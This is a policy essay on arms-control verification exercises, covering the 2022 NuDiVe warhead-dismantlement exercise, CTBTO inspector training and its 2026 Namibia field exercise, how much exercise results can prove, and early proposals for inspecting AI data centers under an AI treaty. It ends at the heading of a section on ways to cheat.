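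The inspectors had to wear full protective suits, which also stopped them from carrying away radioactive dust. They overheated quickly and became dehydrated and dizzy. The same suits had caused complaints in 2019. Because the hosts often allowed only one inspector per task, the team asked for a second, both for safety and as a witness in case of a dispute. The hosts refused on security grounds and offered an extra host to watch over the inspector's health. The inspectors rejected this because a host could not back up an inspector's account. The two sides finally agreed on a "floating" inspector who could watch and give an opinion but not carry out checks.

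This only partly solved the problem. On Thursday 7 April, the hosts took the warhead apart behind closed doors. The next step was to put an electronic seal on the container with the fissile material before it left the room. The hosts wrongly believed that the only suitable laptop had to stay in the equipment room, so they proposed sealing the container there. A lone inspector agreed without asking the team leader. Nobody had swept the equipment room for radiation or sealed its possible exits.

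The inspectors later checked the camera footage. According to their report in Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the unsealed container stood unattended while people talked in the hallway. A host came in and rummaged through a box, and later leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal. Then the only camera with a view of the container went blank for about 20 minutes. Two inspectors were present by that time, but their team would not rely on their word alone, since they might have been distracted or bribed. The laptop for the seal also failed, and the hosts brought in a replacement that nobody had checked.

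On Friday the inspectors announced that they could not rule out diversion. The hosts seemed surprised. They accepted part of the blame but insisted that an inspector had kept the container in sight and that nothing could have gone missing.

Many of the causes were ordinary. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification. There had been no dry run. The short checklist and the full procedures gave different numbers of inspectors for some tasks, which led to repeated arguments. The hosts struggled with their walkie-talkies and switched to WhatsApp.

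The evaluators wanted a controller who could step in when players departed from the procedures, and the organizers thought this might have made the inspection a full success. But the exercise would then not have shown how easily one tired or inexperienced inspector can undo several days of careful work.

### Trust and confidence

In 2009 the two teams became friendlier over the week. The British and Norwegian governments thought this could help build trust if inspectors kept their professional distance. At Jülich in 2022, the evaluators saw the good mood fade each day, although both teams wrote that they had cooperated well.

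The inspectors' confidence did not always match their evidence. Luvania's team was highly confident despite obvious gaps, and it praised Torland's cooperation as exemplary. Ipindovia's inspectors had better instruments but refused to sign off. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* draws a similar lesson from the exercise between Tachonia and Avalonia, where confidence was easy to disrupt. The reports on the 2009 and 2022 exercises do not mention secret orders for the hosts to cheat, so it is unknown whether Luvania's team would have caught a diversion.

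Britain and Norway acknowledged in 2010 that they would need some way to measure confidence. From 2013 they worked with King's College London on student exercises that examined what builds confidence. They had held six by April 2015, with students from universities in countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa.

### What remained out of reach

The initialisation problem remains. By 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative had an information barrier that could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but detecting plutonium does not prove that an item is a warhead. At Jülich, an American device recorded a warhead's radiation pattern as a template and later checked whether an item still matched it. A match helps to show that nobody has swapped the item, provided the first one was real and nobody has tampered with the device. The evaluators found gaps in the custody of the device and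 warned that such gaps could make all later disarmament fake, which would be far worse than losing one warhead's plutonium.

The players in 2009 only pretended to authenticate their equipment. Both Jülich exercises left out the removal of the high explosives, which would need a special facility. An exercise lasting a few days can't show whether seals would survive years in storage, or whether inspectors would still be alert when they inspected the fiftieth warhead.

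A later tabletop exercise, held in Brussels in June 2022 with more than 50 people from 19 countries, covered the transport and long-term storage of warheads (NTI (2022)). *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues (2022)) presents a digital version of NuDiVe, which could give novices some of the practice they lacked at Jülich.

In March 2023 the United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, tried a different approach at a former air defense site near Menzingen in Switzerland. Its inspectors checked that a base held no nuclear weapons, under an imagined agreement to keep warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them (Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*). UNIDIR (2023) reports that their measurements confirmed that one container was empty and picked up an anomaly in another that held depleted uranium. The exercise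 also used satellite images taken at different times of day to test whether outsiders could tell that the site stayed locked down during the visit. This kind of inspection avoids much of the difficulty at Torland's plant, because an empty container has no warhead design to protect.

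## Keeping inspectors trained after Jordan, and Namibia 2026

The CTBTO needs up to 40 inspectors for a single inspection, compared with the six who took part in the exercise at Jülich. After the Jordan exercise ended in December 2014, it did not hold another full exercise for almost 12 years, until the one in the Namibian desert in 2026. In the meantime, it had to replace people who retired or changed jobs, and help the others keep up skills they rarely used at work.

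### The people on the roster

At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had 236 people from 74 states in its training system. Of these, 140 were on the roster of surrogate inspectors and came from the CTBTO's first three training cycles. The other 96 were trainees in a newer "linear training program", which has an introductory block and an advanced course. The CTBTO describes the new program as its model for preparing inspectors once the treaty is in force.

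The first training cycle came before the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan and the second before the 2014 exercise in Jordan, so some people on the roster may have taken their first course almost 20 years before Namibia. In 2009 the CTBTO aimed to have 100 surrogate inspectors after the second cycle. The roster has grown since then, but the total doesn't show how many of the people who searched in Kazakhstan or Jordan are still on it.

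Even a roster of 140 may not be enough to fill a team of 40, because the team needs the right mix of specialists. Extra seismologists would not help if everyone who could run the gas laboratory was busy. An exercise also takes experienced people away from the inspection team, since those who play the inspected state, direct the exercise or judge it need to know how an inspection works.

The participants in Namibia also had far more notice than the few days real inspectors would get. The CTBTO chose the team leaders and their deputies more than a year ahead, so the exercise can't show how many of the 140 would be free to leave at once.

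### Timed tests and online courses

From October to December 2025, the CTBTO ran a remote refresher program for everyone on the roster. Each person's status changed to "pending refresher" until they had completed two timed tests, based on the introductory block and the advanced course. Those who passed were "rostered" again for the next cycle.

This system also helps the CTBTO learn who is still reachable before it needs them, because people who have moved on and no longer answer messages stay off the active list. However, the annual report does not include the number of people who passed, so it is unknown how many surrogate inspectors were up to date just before Namibia.

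A timed test at home can show whether inspectors remember the treaty's deadlines or the steps for handling a sample, but not whether they could still install a seismometer on a steep slope or would notice a road that leads nowhere. Experts criticized the Jordan team for missing obvious signs and underestimating travel times, and a written test would probably not have revealed either weakness.

The CTBTO taught some of these skills in other courses. In a five-day course in November 2025, 23 people from 13 states worked through the full cycle that an inspection team repeats in the field. They updated the search logic (the team's reasoning about where to look next), planned missions, divided up people and equipment, and drafted mission reports. Some roster members helped teach the course, which gave them practice and put newer trainees in touch with people from earlier training cycles.

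In the summer of 2025, another course taught 15 people to analyze data from aftershock monitoring. It lasted seven weeks and combined online seminars with assignments on cloud computers. The seismic sub-team had needed this kind of practice in 2012. The skill suits remote teaching because inspectors do much of the work on a screen.

The designated team leaders and deputies had their own program. Besides the report-writing course in June 2025, they spent two days in London in July working on decision-making and on dealing with the other parties in an inspection, and had online mentoring sessions in September and December. The CTBTO had good reason to prepare leaders separately, because in Kazakhstan the team leader had threatened to walk out over access to a restricted area.

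### Hands on the equipment

The CTBTO does practical work at its Technology Support and Training Centre in Seibersdorf, Austria, where it stores and tests inspection equipment and holds courses. In 2025, 45 experts from 21 states attended eight sessions there, getting to know particular instruments in small groups. These sessions address a problem that arose in Kazakhstan, where some inspectors had to use donated instruments they had never trained on.

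But these sessions reach only a few people at a time. Even if all 45 experts had been surrogate inspectors or trainees, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 236. Someone who missed these sessions and the recent exercises may not have handled an inspection instrument since Jordan.

In April 2025 the center also hosted a course for 28 people from 18 states on supporting an inspection in the field, from planning the deployment to the work after the inspection. It covered health, safety and security, which had been neglected in the September 2012 rehearsal.

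Trainees also needed a stable set of rules to learn. States were still working on the draft inspection manual, but the CTBTO kept the version for Namibia unchanged while people prepared. The exercise therefore tested a text that the states may since have revised. In November 2025, ten experts from eight states systematically compared the draft manual with the CTBTO's own working documents for inspections for the first time.

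### Directed exercises in Austria and a build-up exercise in Hungary

In Vienna in 2019, the CTBTO rehearsed launching an inspection. Its program for 2022 to 2025 led up to the third integrated exercise. The CTBTO planned three directed exercises at Bruckneudorf in Austria over four weeks in September 2023, according to its *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. One covered support for field operations, another the collection and processing of environmental samples, and the third the flow of data, all of which had caused trouble in earlier exercises.

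The program also included a tabletop exercise for senior managers in December 2023. A build-up exercise followed in the summer of 2024 near Gyöngyös, Hungary, 80 kilometers from Budapest, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024). The CTBTO had planned to spend three weeks on the continuation period and its slower underground methods.

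The inspection area in Hungary covered 382 square kilometers, a little over a third of the treaty's maximum, and the team worked from a 6,000-square-meter base. According to Scoop, the CTBTO chose the site because its varied, moderately mountainous terrain would make the search harder. This was a sensible choice after the trouble that steep slopes had caused in Jordan.

The people playing the inspected state were also harder to deal with. They offered several plausible explanations for the event that had triggered the inspection, and they used their invented country's laws on private property (MacLeod, Gaya Pique and colleagues, 2025, *realistic Inspected State Party as a required OSI integrated exercise participant*).

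Inspectors have more work when a state suggests other causes besides an earthquake, because ruling out the earthquake is no longer enough. The team has to find observations that would distinguish a nuclear explosion from each of the alternatives. Rules on private property also delay inspectors, since even a suspicious place may be off limits until someone has arranged access. In Jordan the inspectors had bargained with real landowners, but in Hungary the inspected state used private property as part of its strategy.

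The paper, which MacLeod wrote with colleagues from the CTBTO and Sri Lanka, also covers these players' training, equipment and resources, which planners had neglected before Jordan. It treats a realistic inspected state as a requirement for an integrated exercise.

After the exercise, 76 experts from 41 states met in Vienna for five days to review what had happened in Austria and Hungary. CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* reports that they identified gaps in both techniques and procedures, but it does not name them. Some later purchases suggest what was missing. Following lessons from Hungary, the CTBTO improved the base's infrastructure and power distribution and received two sets of generators. It also received five more of the pods that carry equipment on cargo aircraft. The electricity supply was apparently still a problem 16 years after the generators had stalled in Kazakhstan.

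The CTBTO says it tracks its response to each finding from the build-up exercise and the workshop until it can close the item. This is more systematic than relying on memory, which matters when full exercises are 12 years apart. Some people also provided continuity. Oleg Rozhkov headed the inspection division during both the Jordan and Namibia exercises, and MacLeod worked on the preparations for Jordan and the exercise in Hungary.

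### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The third integrated exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025. When the CTBTO announced this in July 2023, it expected more than 180 participants and about 120 tons of equipment. It had looked for a large, fairly remote area with moderate relief, natural or artificial features that would interest inspectors, local support and a politically committed host. CTBTO staff had visited Sri Lanka and found that it met these criteria.

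Sri Lanka was still preparing to host the exercise on 2 January 2025, when its deputy defense minister chaired a planning meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025). The ministry expected hundreds of foreign delegates and more than 10 million euros in revenue. In February, Sri Lanka told the other signatory states that it could not host the exercise, but CTBTO gives no reason.

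Namibia had already offered to host an exercise in 2022. The CTBTO looked at that offer again and decided that the proposed area, facilities and local support were still suitable. In May 2025 the signatory states agreed that the CTBTO should negotiate with Namibia, and a small delegation went there in June. Namibia confirmed in November that it would host the exercise, less than 11 months before it was due to begin.

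The move delayed the exercise by a year, so trainees and roster members had to stay ready for longer. The planners had most of the general scenario by then, but they had to find new places for evidence. A site visit in October 2025 was meant to help them choose these before outside experts reviewed the scenario. It probably helped that Namibia had already offered to host, and a second possible host is a useful precaution when an organization needs a thousand square kilometers of a country's land.

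The exercise also grew between the two plans. CTBTO (2025) expected around 250 participants and about 150 tonnes of equipment in Namibia, roughly as much equipment as in Jordan.

### What had changed since Jordan

Summers and Bramnik list what was available for each of the treaty's 17 techniques. The table shows the techniques for which this had changed or a gap remained.

| Technique | Jordan, 2014 | Planned for Namibia, 2026 |
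|---|---|---|
| Video | Partly used | Fully available |
| Infrared and other multispectral imaging | At least partly used, with help from states | Fully available |
| Listening for aftershocks | Fully used | Fully available, and stations can transmit their data |
| Active seismic surveys | Partly used, with help from states | Fully available, with a hired source of vibrations |
| Electrical conductivity of the ground | Partly used | Fully available |
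| Measuring radioactive xenon | Used, with help from states | Fully available |
| Measuring argon-37 | Used, with help from states | Analysis away from the site; field system still in development |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Sensors available, but no means of processing the data |
| Drilling | Not used | Concept only |

The number of techniques had hardly changed. Jordan's inspectors used 15, some of them only partly, and 14 were fully available for Namibia. The CTBTO's reliance on signatory states changed more. In 2014 it had needed their help with about a third of the techniques. By 2026 it no longer listed this dependence, although it still had to hire the source for active seismic surveys and the equipment for mapping magnetic fields from the air. An organization with its own instruments could start packing for a real inspection without first asking governments what they could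 lend.

In Namibia, the CTBTO planned to analyze argon-37 samples off site, although the base in Jordan had a portable laboratory that could detect the gas. It had ordered a prototype field system in late 2024, but the system was still in the design phase a year later. Argon-37 decays slowly, so a week of transport would reduce the signal by only about 13 percent. The bigger problem would be that inspectors had to choose their next sites without the result.

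Seismic stations that transmit their own data should save crews a good deal of driving. The equipment for the initial overflight had also improved. Up to four inspectors could record their observations at once, and the system added the location to each record and stored everything centrally, with sound and video. Inspectors get only one first look at the whole area, and in Jordan a camera had failed on an early flight.

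The inspectors also had a newer information system to help them decide where to search. They use it to enter and rank their questions about a zone, plan missions to answer them, and record what they find. The team should be able to look up why it dropped a place from the list, though the system won't make choosing places any easier.

In late 2025, 13 experts from seven states tried several underground methods at a cave in western Slovakia. One was distributed acoustic sensing, in which a fiber-optic cable picks up vibrations along its whole length. This was its first use for an active seismic survey in inspection work, and China provided much of the technical support. The cave was presumably useful because it gave the experts a real cavity to look for, similar in some ways to the one an underground explosion leaves.

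Canada agreed to supply two gamma radiation imagers, which can detect radiation from every direction, and to help pay for shipping equipment to and from Namibia. Tests of a prototype went well. The published accounts do not show which of the new instruments worked in the desert.

### The search in the Erongo Region

The exercise, the first of its kind in Africa, ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) gives 5 October as the start, perhaps because it counts some of the preparations. Floyd told Chernenko that the participants came from more than 60 countries, compared with 44 to 50 for Jordan. In the provisional plan, 32 percent of the participants were CTBTO staff, 25 percent were experts from North America and Western Europe, and 10 percent were African experts.

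The planners chose the port of Walvis Bay as the point of entry and the coastal town of Swakopmund as the base. Staff in Vienna and Seibersdorf supported them remotely. The equipment came by sea and air, and sea freight from Europe takes weeks, so the exercise can't have tested whether all 150 tonnes could reach a border within six days.

*N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that by 16 October, inspection teams had started to search an area of about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. The N$150 million in the headline is probably worth 8 to 10 million US dollars. If it covers the same things as the secretariat's 10 million dollars for Jordan, the cost had not risen in 12 years.

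The area stretched from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing uranium mine and the Valencia project, and included desert, rock formations, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium. It was in some ways a harder setting than Jordan, because observers on an inspection look for new roads, scraped earth and unexplained equipment, and a mining district has plenty of all three for innocent reasons. The American team at Snezhinsk in 1998 had gone straight to the mines and found nothing there.

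The uranium would also complicate radiation surveys. Natural uranium and its decay products emit gamma rays, so a high reading would not by itself suggest a nuclear test. The inspectors would have to pick out traces of an explosion, such as cesium-137. This part of the search would have been easier at a site with a low natural background, but also less useful as practice.

It is less clear how much of the evidence was real. Floyd said that the planted clues included no nuclear material, and Namib Times wrote beforehand that the exercise would use artificially generated data, with no explosives, radiation or real explosions. Summers and Bramnik also mention preparing data for the different techniques. In Jordan, the designers had used real chemical explosions and radioactive gas.

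If the Namibian organizers did nothing similar, the exercise tested whether inspectors could find suspicious places and interpret data, but tested their instruments less well than the exercise in Jordan had. The organizers may have added gas to samples later, in a laboratory elsewhere, which would be consistent with what Floyd and the newspaper said. The promise to avoid explosions and radiation was also practical, because local people had to accept the exercise.

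Namibian officials had spent months explaining the exercise to local residents. A committee from several ministries visited Walvis Bay, Swakopmund and Arandis to answer questions, and talked to students about careers in monitoring. Namib Times' *Namibia to Host Historic Global Nuclear Monitoring Exercise* (2026) reports that the government also planned a media center with daily briefings.

About 80 ambassadors, officials and experts were due to visit in late October, when inspection teams would demonstrate their techniques. The exercise in Hungary had included a similar two-day visit. Demonstrations are understandable for an organization that depends on governments for money and is still waiting for nine of them to ratify the treaty, but they interrupt the search in a way that wouldn't happen during a real inspection.

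### Russian experts in Namibia

Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, saying it wanted to restore parity with the United States, which has never ratified. When Chernenko asked whether Russian experts were taking part in Namibia, Floyd answered, "Yes, of course!" He did not say how many there were or what roles they had.

Russia remained a signatory and continued its technical cooperation. It hosts 32 of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities and completed the last of them in December 2023, shortly after the withdrawal. Floyd said that Russia keeps its stations running and sends the data to Vienna. The American boycott of 2001 had deprived the CTBTO of people who knew what a nuclear test site looks like, and Russia's continued involvement prevented a second such loss.

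The political background was more serious than in 2014. Over the previous year, several states had spoken of a need to resume testing, and the United States had accused China of testing in secret, which China denied. Floyd acknowledged that the monitoring network would never detect the very smallest explosions. In such cases, he said, states would rely first on confidence-building measures and consultation, then on an inspection if doubts remained.

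An inspection after a very small explosion would also be harder than the ones the CTBTO has rehearsed. The scenarios in Kazakhstan and Jordan began with a tremor that gave the team a rough location. If the network had recorded nothing, another state would have to base its request on its own evidence, and the inspectors might know much less about where to begin.

### Waiting for the results

The exercise has ended, but neither its evaluation nor the inspection team's findings are public yet. Summers and Bramnik describe its aim as showing and assessing current capability and finding what needs more work. On 5 November, while the search was still under way, Africanews wrote that the exercise would prove whether the inspection system could work when needed, which is a lot to expect of one exercise.

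Two of their objectives were to make sure that the CTBTO had kept its abilities and to evaluate its progress since 2015. The exercise was the first chance to check the whole system after 12 years in which most people had practiced only parts of an inspection. That check would be more useful if the evaluators reported separately on surrogate inspectors who had been in Jordan, those who had trained recently and those whose main preparation was a refresher test.

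The CTBTO began preparing the evaluation in 2025. It drew on the evaluators' experience in Hungary and continued to develop the software that collects their observations. Its program for 2026 and 2027 includes a review of the exercise, followed by a multi-year plan to have inspections ready by the time the treaty takes effect. The first review workshop on the Jordan exercise took place about four months after it ended. A similar timetable would put the first detailed discussion of Namibia in the spring of 2027.

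## What an exercise result says about inspectors' skill

Even if the evaluators judge the Namibia exercise a success, the CTBTO's inspectors may not be ready for a real inspection. One team searched one area once, with a control team there to keep the exercise moving. A real team would be looking for evidence that nobody had planted, and it would include people who didn't take part in the exercise.

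Disaster planners have the same problem. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, write that completing an exercise shows something about preparedness, but it isn't always clear what or how much. They suggest estimating reliability, the probability that an organization will deliver a given level of service at a future incident. In their example, a relief system has plans to feed 1,000 people for a week. If poor coordination cuts its capacity by 10 percent, it feeds 900, and if several things go wrong at once, it may feed only 600. Reliability depends on how often each outcome would occur, which a single exercise can't show because it produces only one of them.

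For the CTBTO, the equivalent would be the chance that a team drawn from the roster finds the traces of a nuclear test before they fade. No published evaluation appears to estimate this chance.

### How the evaluators work and what they publish

CTBTO's evaluators use several methods, each suited to finding different faults. A desk review of plans and logs can show that a procedure is missing or that someone missed a deadline. An observer in the field can see a crew skip a step, and the crew can explain why in an interview. Questionnaires reach everyone. After the Jordan exercise, all participants received an online feedback form, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015).

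Questionnaires mostly record opinions, though, and inspectors can be overconfident, as they were in Norway. Skryabina and colleagues, who study health emergency exercises, note a lack of reliable and validated tools for evaluating them. They tested their own questionnaire, partly by having 27 people answer it twice to check whether the answers were stable. It asks participants how prepared they think they and their organizations are, so even if it is very reliable, it doesn't measure their skill.

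The evaluators of the Jordan exercise and its build-up exercises had a common concept paper, a framework for each exercise and guides for collecting data. John Walker, who led the evaluation in Jordan, presented a possible scoring system in 2012 (Sweeney), but no scores from Jordan appear to be public.

The CTBTO calls its evaluations independent, and outside experts take part in them. But one of the CTBTO's own sections, Quality Management and Performance Monitoring, is responsible for evaluation, according to *Institution Background*, a profile from UNEG, the United Nations' network of evaluation offices. The CTBTO's public accounts do not make clear how it picks the outside experts. Few people know enough about inspections to judge one, so evaluators will often be assessing people they have worked with before.

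The public sees little of the exercise results. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* includes the evaluation team's report on the 1998 exercise in Snezhinsk, but the full evaluations of the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan don't appear to be public. There is a decent argument for some secrecy, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help a state that wanted to hide a test. But secrecy also forces outsiders to rely on summaries by people with a stake in the result.

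### Reasons to doubt a success

Everyone in an exercise knows it isn't real. The inspectors in Namibia knew that someone had hidden things for them to find and that evaluators were watching, which probably made them more attentive than they would be in the seventh week of a real search. Organizers can't remove this knowledge, but they can leave inspectors unsure whether an explosion took place, as they did in Kazakhstan. They can also test some things without warning. For example, the CTBTO could ask everyone on its roster, unannounced, whether they would be free to leave within two days.

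Planted evidence can make an exercise circular, because the organizers may hide what they know the team can find. Before the Jordan exercise, members of the scenario task force visited the site to check that the modifications matched their story. They also prepared a guidebook of possible injects for the control team. But evaluators need to know what was hidden, because otherwise they couldn't tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one. It would help to hide many items, from the obvious to the nearly undetectable, and to publish a list of what the team missed. Accounts of the Kazakhstan exercise do part of this by reporting roughly how many clues the inspectors identified.

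The host also cooperates more than a guilty government would. The people playing Maridia obstructed the inspectors in 2014, but Jordan itself had signed four arrangements with the CTBTO to allow the exercise. Two months beforehand, the Maridian players toured the inspection area and heard a briefing from the scenario team, which was realistic because a guilty state would know its own site. The limits on obstruction were less realistic, because Maridia could delay the drilling machines but presumably could not close the airport.

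The CTBTO can fairly reply that a state that closes the airport has broken the treaty, and inspectors could do little about it. An exercise can still test how inspectors respond to lawful obstruction, even if the organizers script it. As Jackson and McKay explain, a scripted failure shows how well people adapt, though not how often such failures happen.

Equipment is another weak point of exercises, because it arrives on schedule. Staff tested one of the gas analysis systems for Jordan over several months, and states contributed more than 60 tonnes of equipment in time for packing. The CTBTO reported only a few problems in the field, none critical. A real launch would be far more hurried. The CTBTO rehearses the launch separately, which is cheaper and lets evaluators examine it closely, but separate tests miss how one part of an inspection affects another. For example, if a container missed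 its flight, the team might have to start searching without seismometers while the aftershocks died away.

Finally, a team's result may depend mostly on a few experienced members. In 2014, the CTBTO selected people for specialist courses based on their planned roles in the Jordan exercise, so the extra preparation went to the people evaluators would later watch. This was legitimate, because the CTBTO would also want its best people for a real inspection. However, evaluators can learn little from that team's result about the rest of the roster.

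The best general reply to these objections is that exercises are meant to find faults. All of these conditions make success easier, so a failure is stronger evidence of a real weakness. If a generator stalls after months of preparation, it would probably stall in a real emergency too. The Kazakhstan exercise was useful for finding faults, judging by the list of weaknesses in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*.

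This reply depends on people noticing the faults and taking them seriously. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants rated them lowest for identifying key gaps. *Role of Exercises and Drills in the Evaluation of Public Health* (Gebbie, Valas and colleagues, 2006) warns that a poor exercise may do more harm than good if it creates a false sense of security. Global Issues published Lassina Zerbo's claim that hiding a nuclear explosion from the CTBTO was hopeless in *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), 13 days after the Jordan exercise ended and more than three months before the first review workshop.

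### How many successes would be enough

Suppose an inspection team has a fixed probability *p* of succeeding, and that it succeeds in all *n* of *n* comparable and independent trials. The probability of such a run is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To find the lowest success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to one in 20:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

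| Successes without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

After one success, the inspectors' true success rate could be as low as 5 percent. It is probably higher, and there may be other good reasons to think so, but one exercise isn't enough to show it. Raising the lower bound to 95 percent would take 59 successes in a row, or 93 trials if one of them fails. The CTBTO has held its full exercises nine years apart on average. At that pace, 59 of them would take more than 500 years, and if each cost as much as the one in Jordan, the total would be about $600 million.

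A single failure only rules out success rates above 95 percent, so it is statistically no more informative than a single success. It is more useful in practice because staff can look for the cause and fix it.

The three full exercises don't justify even the 37 percent in the table. In Kazakhstan the correct answer was that there was no evidence of an explosion, so the exercise tested whether inspectors would raise a false alarm. A team could have given that answer without inspecting anything. In Jordan the correct answer was that there probably had been an explosion, so that exercise tested whether inspectors would miss one. That is one trial of each kind, and the findings from Namibia aren't public yet.

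The inspectors' instruments and terrain also differed between exercises, and the evidence ranged from invented laboratory results to real gas. Exercise design varies in other fields too. In *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness* (Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues, 2005), experts rated the design of 37 American public health exercises against 14 criteria, and the scores varied substantially. Comparison is harder still for the CTBTO because it tries to learn from each exercise. It replaces equipment, rewrites procedures and trains new people, so it never tests the same system twice.

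Jackson and McKay's solution is to count particular failures across a whole program of exercises, sorting them into problems with planning, equipment, people and outside conditions. The stalled generators in Kazakhstan and the power supply that needed improving after Hungary would be counted together, although the two exercises had little else in common. To turn the counts into rates, evaluators would also have to record every time the electricity worked.

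### Testing people, teams and procedures separately

Small tests can reach useful numbers much faster. An instructor at Los Alamos could give a trainee 20 sealed containers in a few days, and a trainee who judged all of them correctly would have a lower bound of 86 percent on their accuracy. A visual observer could check 59 aerial photographs in an afternoon, some with fresh earthworks and some without. Everyone on the roster could take the same test and get an individual score.

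The CTBTO already tests laboratories this way. Every year it holds a Proficiency Test Exercise to compare the 16 radionuclide laboratories that support its monitoring network. To train surrogate inspectors before the Jordan exercise, it also gave them recordings of real aftershocks from a 2013 earthquake sequence in Ebreichsdorf, Austria. Scoring everyone on the same recordings would require little change to that training.

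Testing someone on 20 containers is not equivalent to observing them in 20 inspections. The 86 percent applies only to similar containers under similar conditions. Small tests measure individual skill well because they leave out most of what makes an inspection difficult. Someone who spots every earthwork in a photograph, for example, may miss one after 12 hours in a van.

Evaluators can measure a team's skill only if several teams work on the same problem. At Snezhinsk in 1998, the two teams had different scenarios, so the evaluators could not tell which strategy was better. A fair comparison would have given both teams the same area, in a scenario that neither side had written. Such a comparison is affordable as a tabletop exercise. The organizers could also remove the leader or the most experienced seismologist halfway through to see whether the others could carry on.

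To test a procedure, organizers can give the same instructions to several competent teams. If every team gets stuck at the same step, the instructions are probably at fault. The inconsistent checklist in the 2022 warhead exercise at Jülich was clearly a fault in the instructions. Other cases are harder to classify. An inspector working alone there agreed to seal a container in an unchecked room. The mistake was partly the inspector's, but the team had left one person to decide, and the procedures had not prevented it.

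Unfinished procedures make it even harder to separate the causes of an exercise result. By late May 2014, experts had reviewed and approved 48 of the 83 procedural documents submitted for the Jordan exercise. The other 35 were still drafts that inspectors were allowed to use. If inspectors did badly with one of those drafts, evaluators would have had trouble telling whether the inspectors or the draft needed improvement.

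A full exercise is still the only test of how all the parts work together. Robert Floyd told Chernenko that the realism in Namibia was useful because nobody can foresee everything when planning only on paper.

### Whether exercise results predict field performance

The CTBTO has no real inspections to compare with its exercises, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Public health agencies hold many exercises and also deal with real emergencies, but *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of exercises on real performance "an underdeveloped area of research", supported mainly by a few studies of healthcare and first responders. Its review of how to design better exercises found 15 relevant studies. Ten evaluated a single exercise, and only six reported enough detail to meet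 more than half of the quality criteria.

Part of the reason is that disasters are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but there had been too few large emergencies for researchers to learn much from statistics about what predicts a good response.

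Some evidence suggests that exercises improve performance. Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, although they were judging themselves. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) found that hospitals that had held more exercises performed better, but that the number of recent trainings attended and years of preparedness experience made no difference. If the same is true of inspectors, refresher courses can't replace field practice. But the hospital result may only reflect that well-run hospitals hold more exercises. The study also concerns the benefits of practice, and a hospital could benefit from an exercise even if its score didn't predict its later performance.

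Safeguards offer a better opportunity to test whether exercise results predict later performance, because IAEA inspectors go on to measure nuclear material in their regular work. If the records identify who took each measurement, the IAEA could check whether the most accurate trainees at Los Alamos also became the most accurate inspectors. No such comparison appears to be public.

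## What inspectors of AI data centers would have to do

No treaty yet limits how states develop artificial intelligence, so nobody knows from experience what inspectors would have to practice. But researchers have proposed several ways to verify such a treaty, and their proposals imply a fairly concrete list of tasks.

Most of the proposals start with hardware. Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built to run enormous numbers of calculations, and use similar chips to run the finished models. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together in a cluster. These chips are expensive, they need a lot of electricity and few companies can make them, so inspectors could track them more easily than software or data.

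### The first lists, 2023 and 2024

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether an AI treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear ones. He assumed that accelerators would contain a mechanism that showed whether their users had followed the rules. Inspectors would visit data centers to confirm that the mechanism was there and that nobody had tampered with it.

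For each likely objection, he then looked for a nuclear agreement that had overcome a similar one. States might not want to disclose where their data centers are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His rough calculations suggested that inspections would cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. He answered the objection that there are no precedents by pointing out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

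Baker concluded that AI verification could be manageable if someone first developed a secure and affordable way to check the chips without exposing secrets, and if states first set up a limited system that they could expand later. This conclusion depends mostly on the chip checks, which researchers still listed as an unsolved problem in 2025.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Five need little or no access to the suspected state: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Two would use functions built into chips to report their location or a forbidden use. The other three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers.

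At a data center, inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, look for tampering, check that the total computing power was within the agreed limit, and examine records of large training runs. At a chip factory, they could estimate the maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. At a developer's offices, they would review code, check that staff had carried out the required safety tests, and ask them about their concerns.

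Wasil and colleagues think data center inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs. Without logs, an inspector can establish how much computing power a data center has, but not what that power has been used for.

### Four ways to cheat

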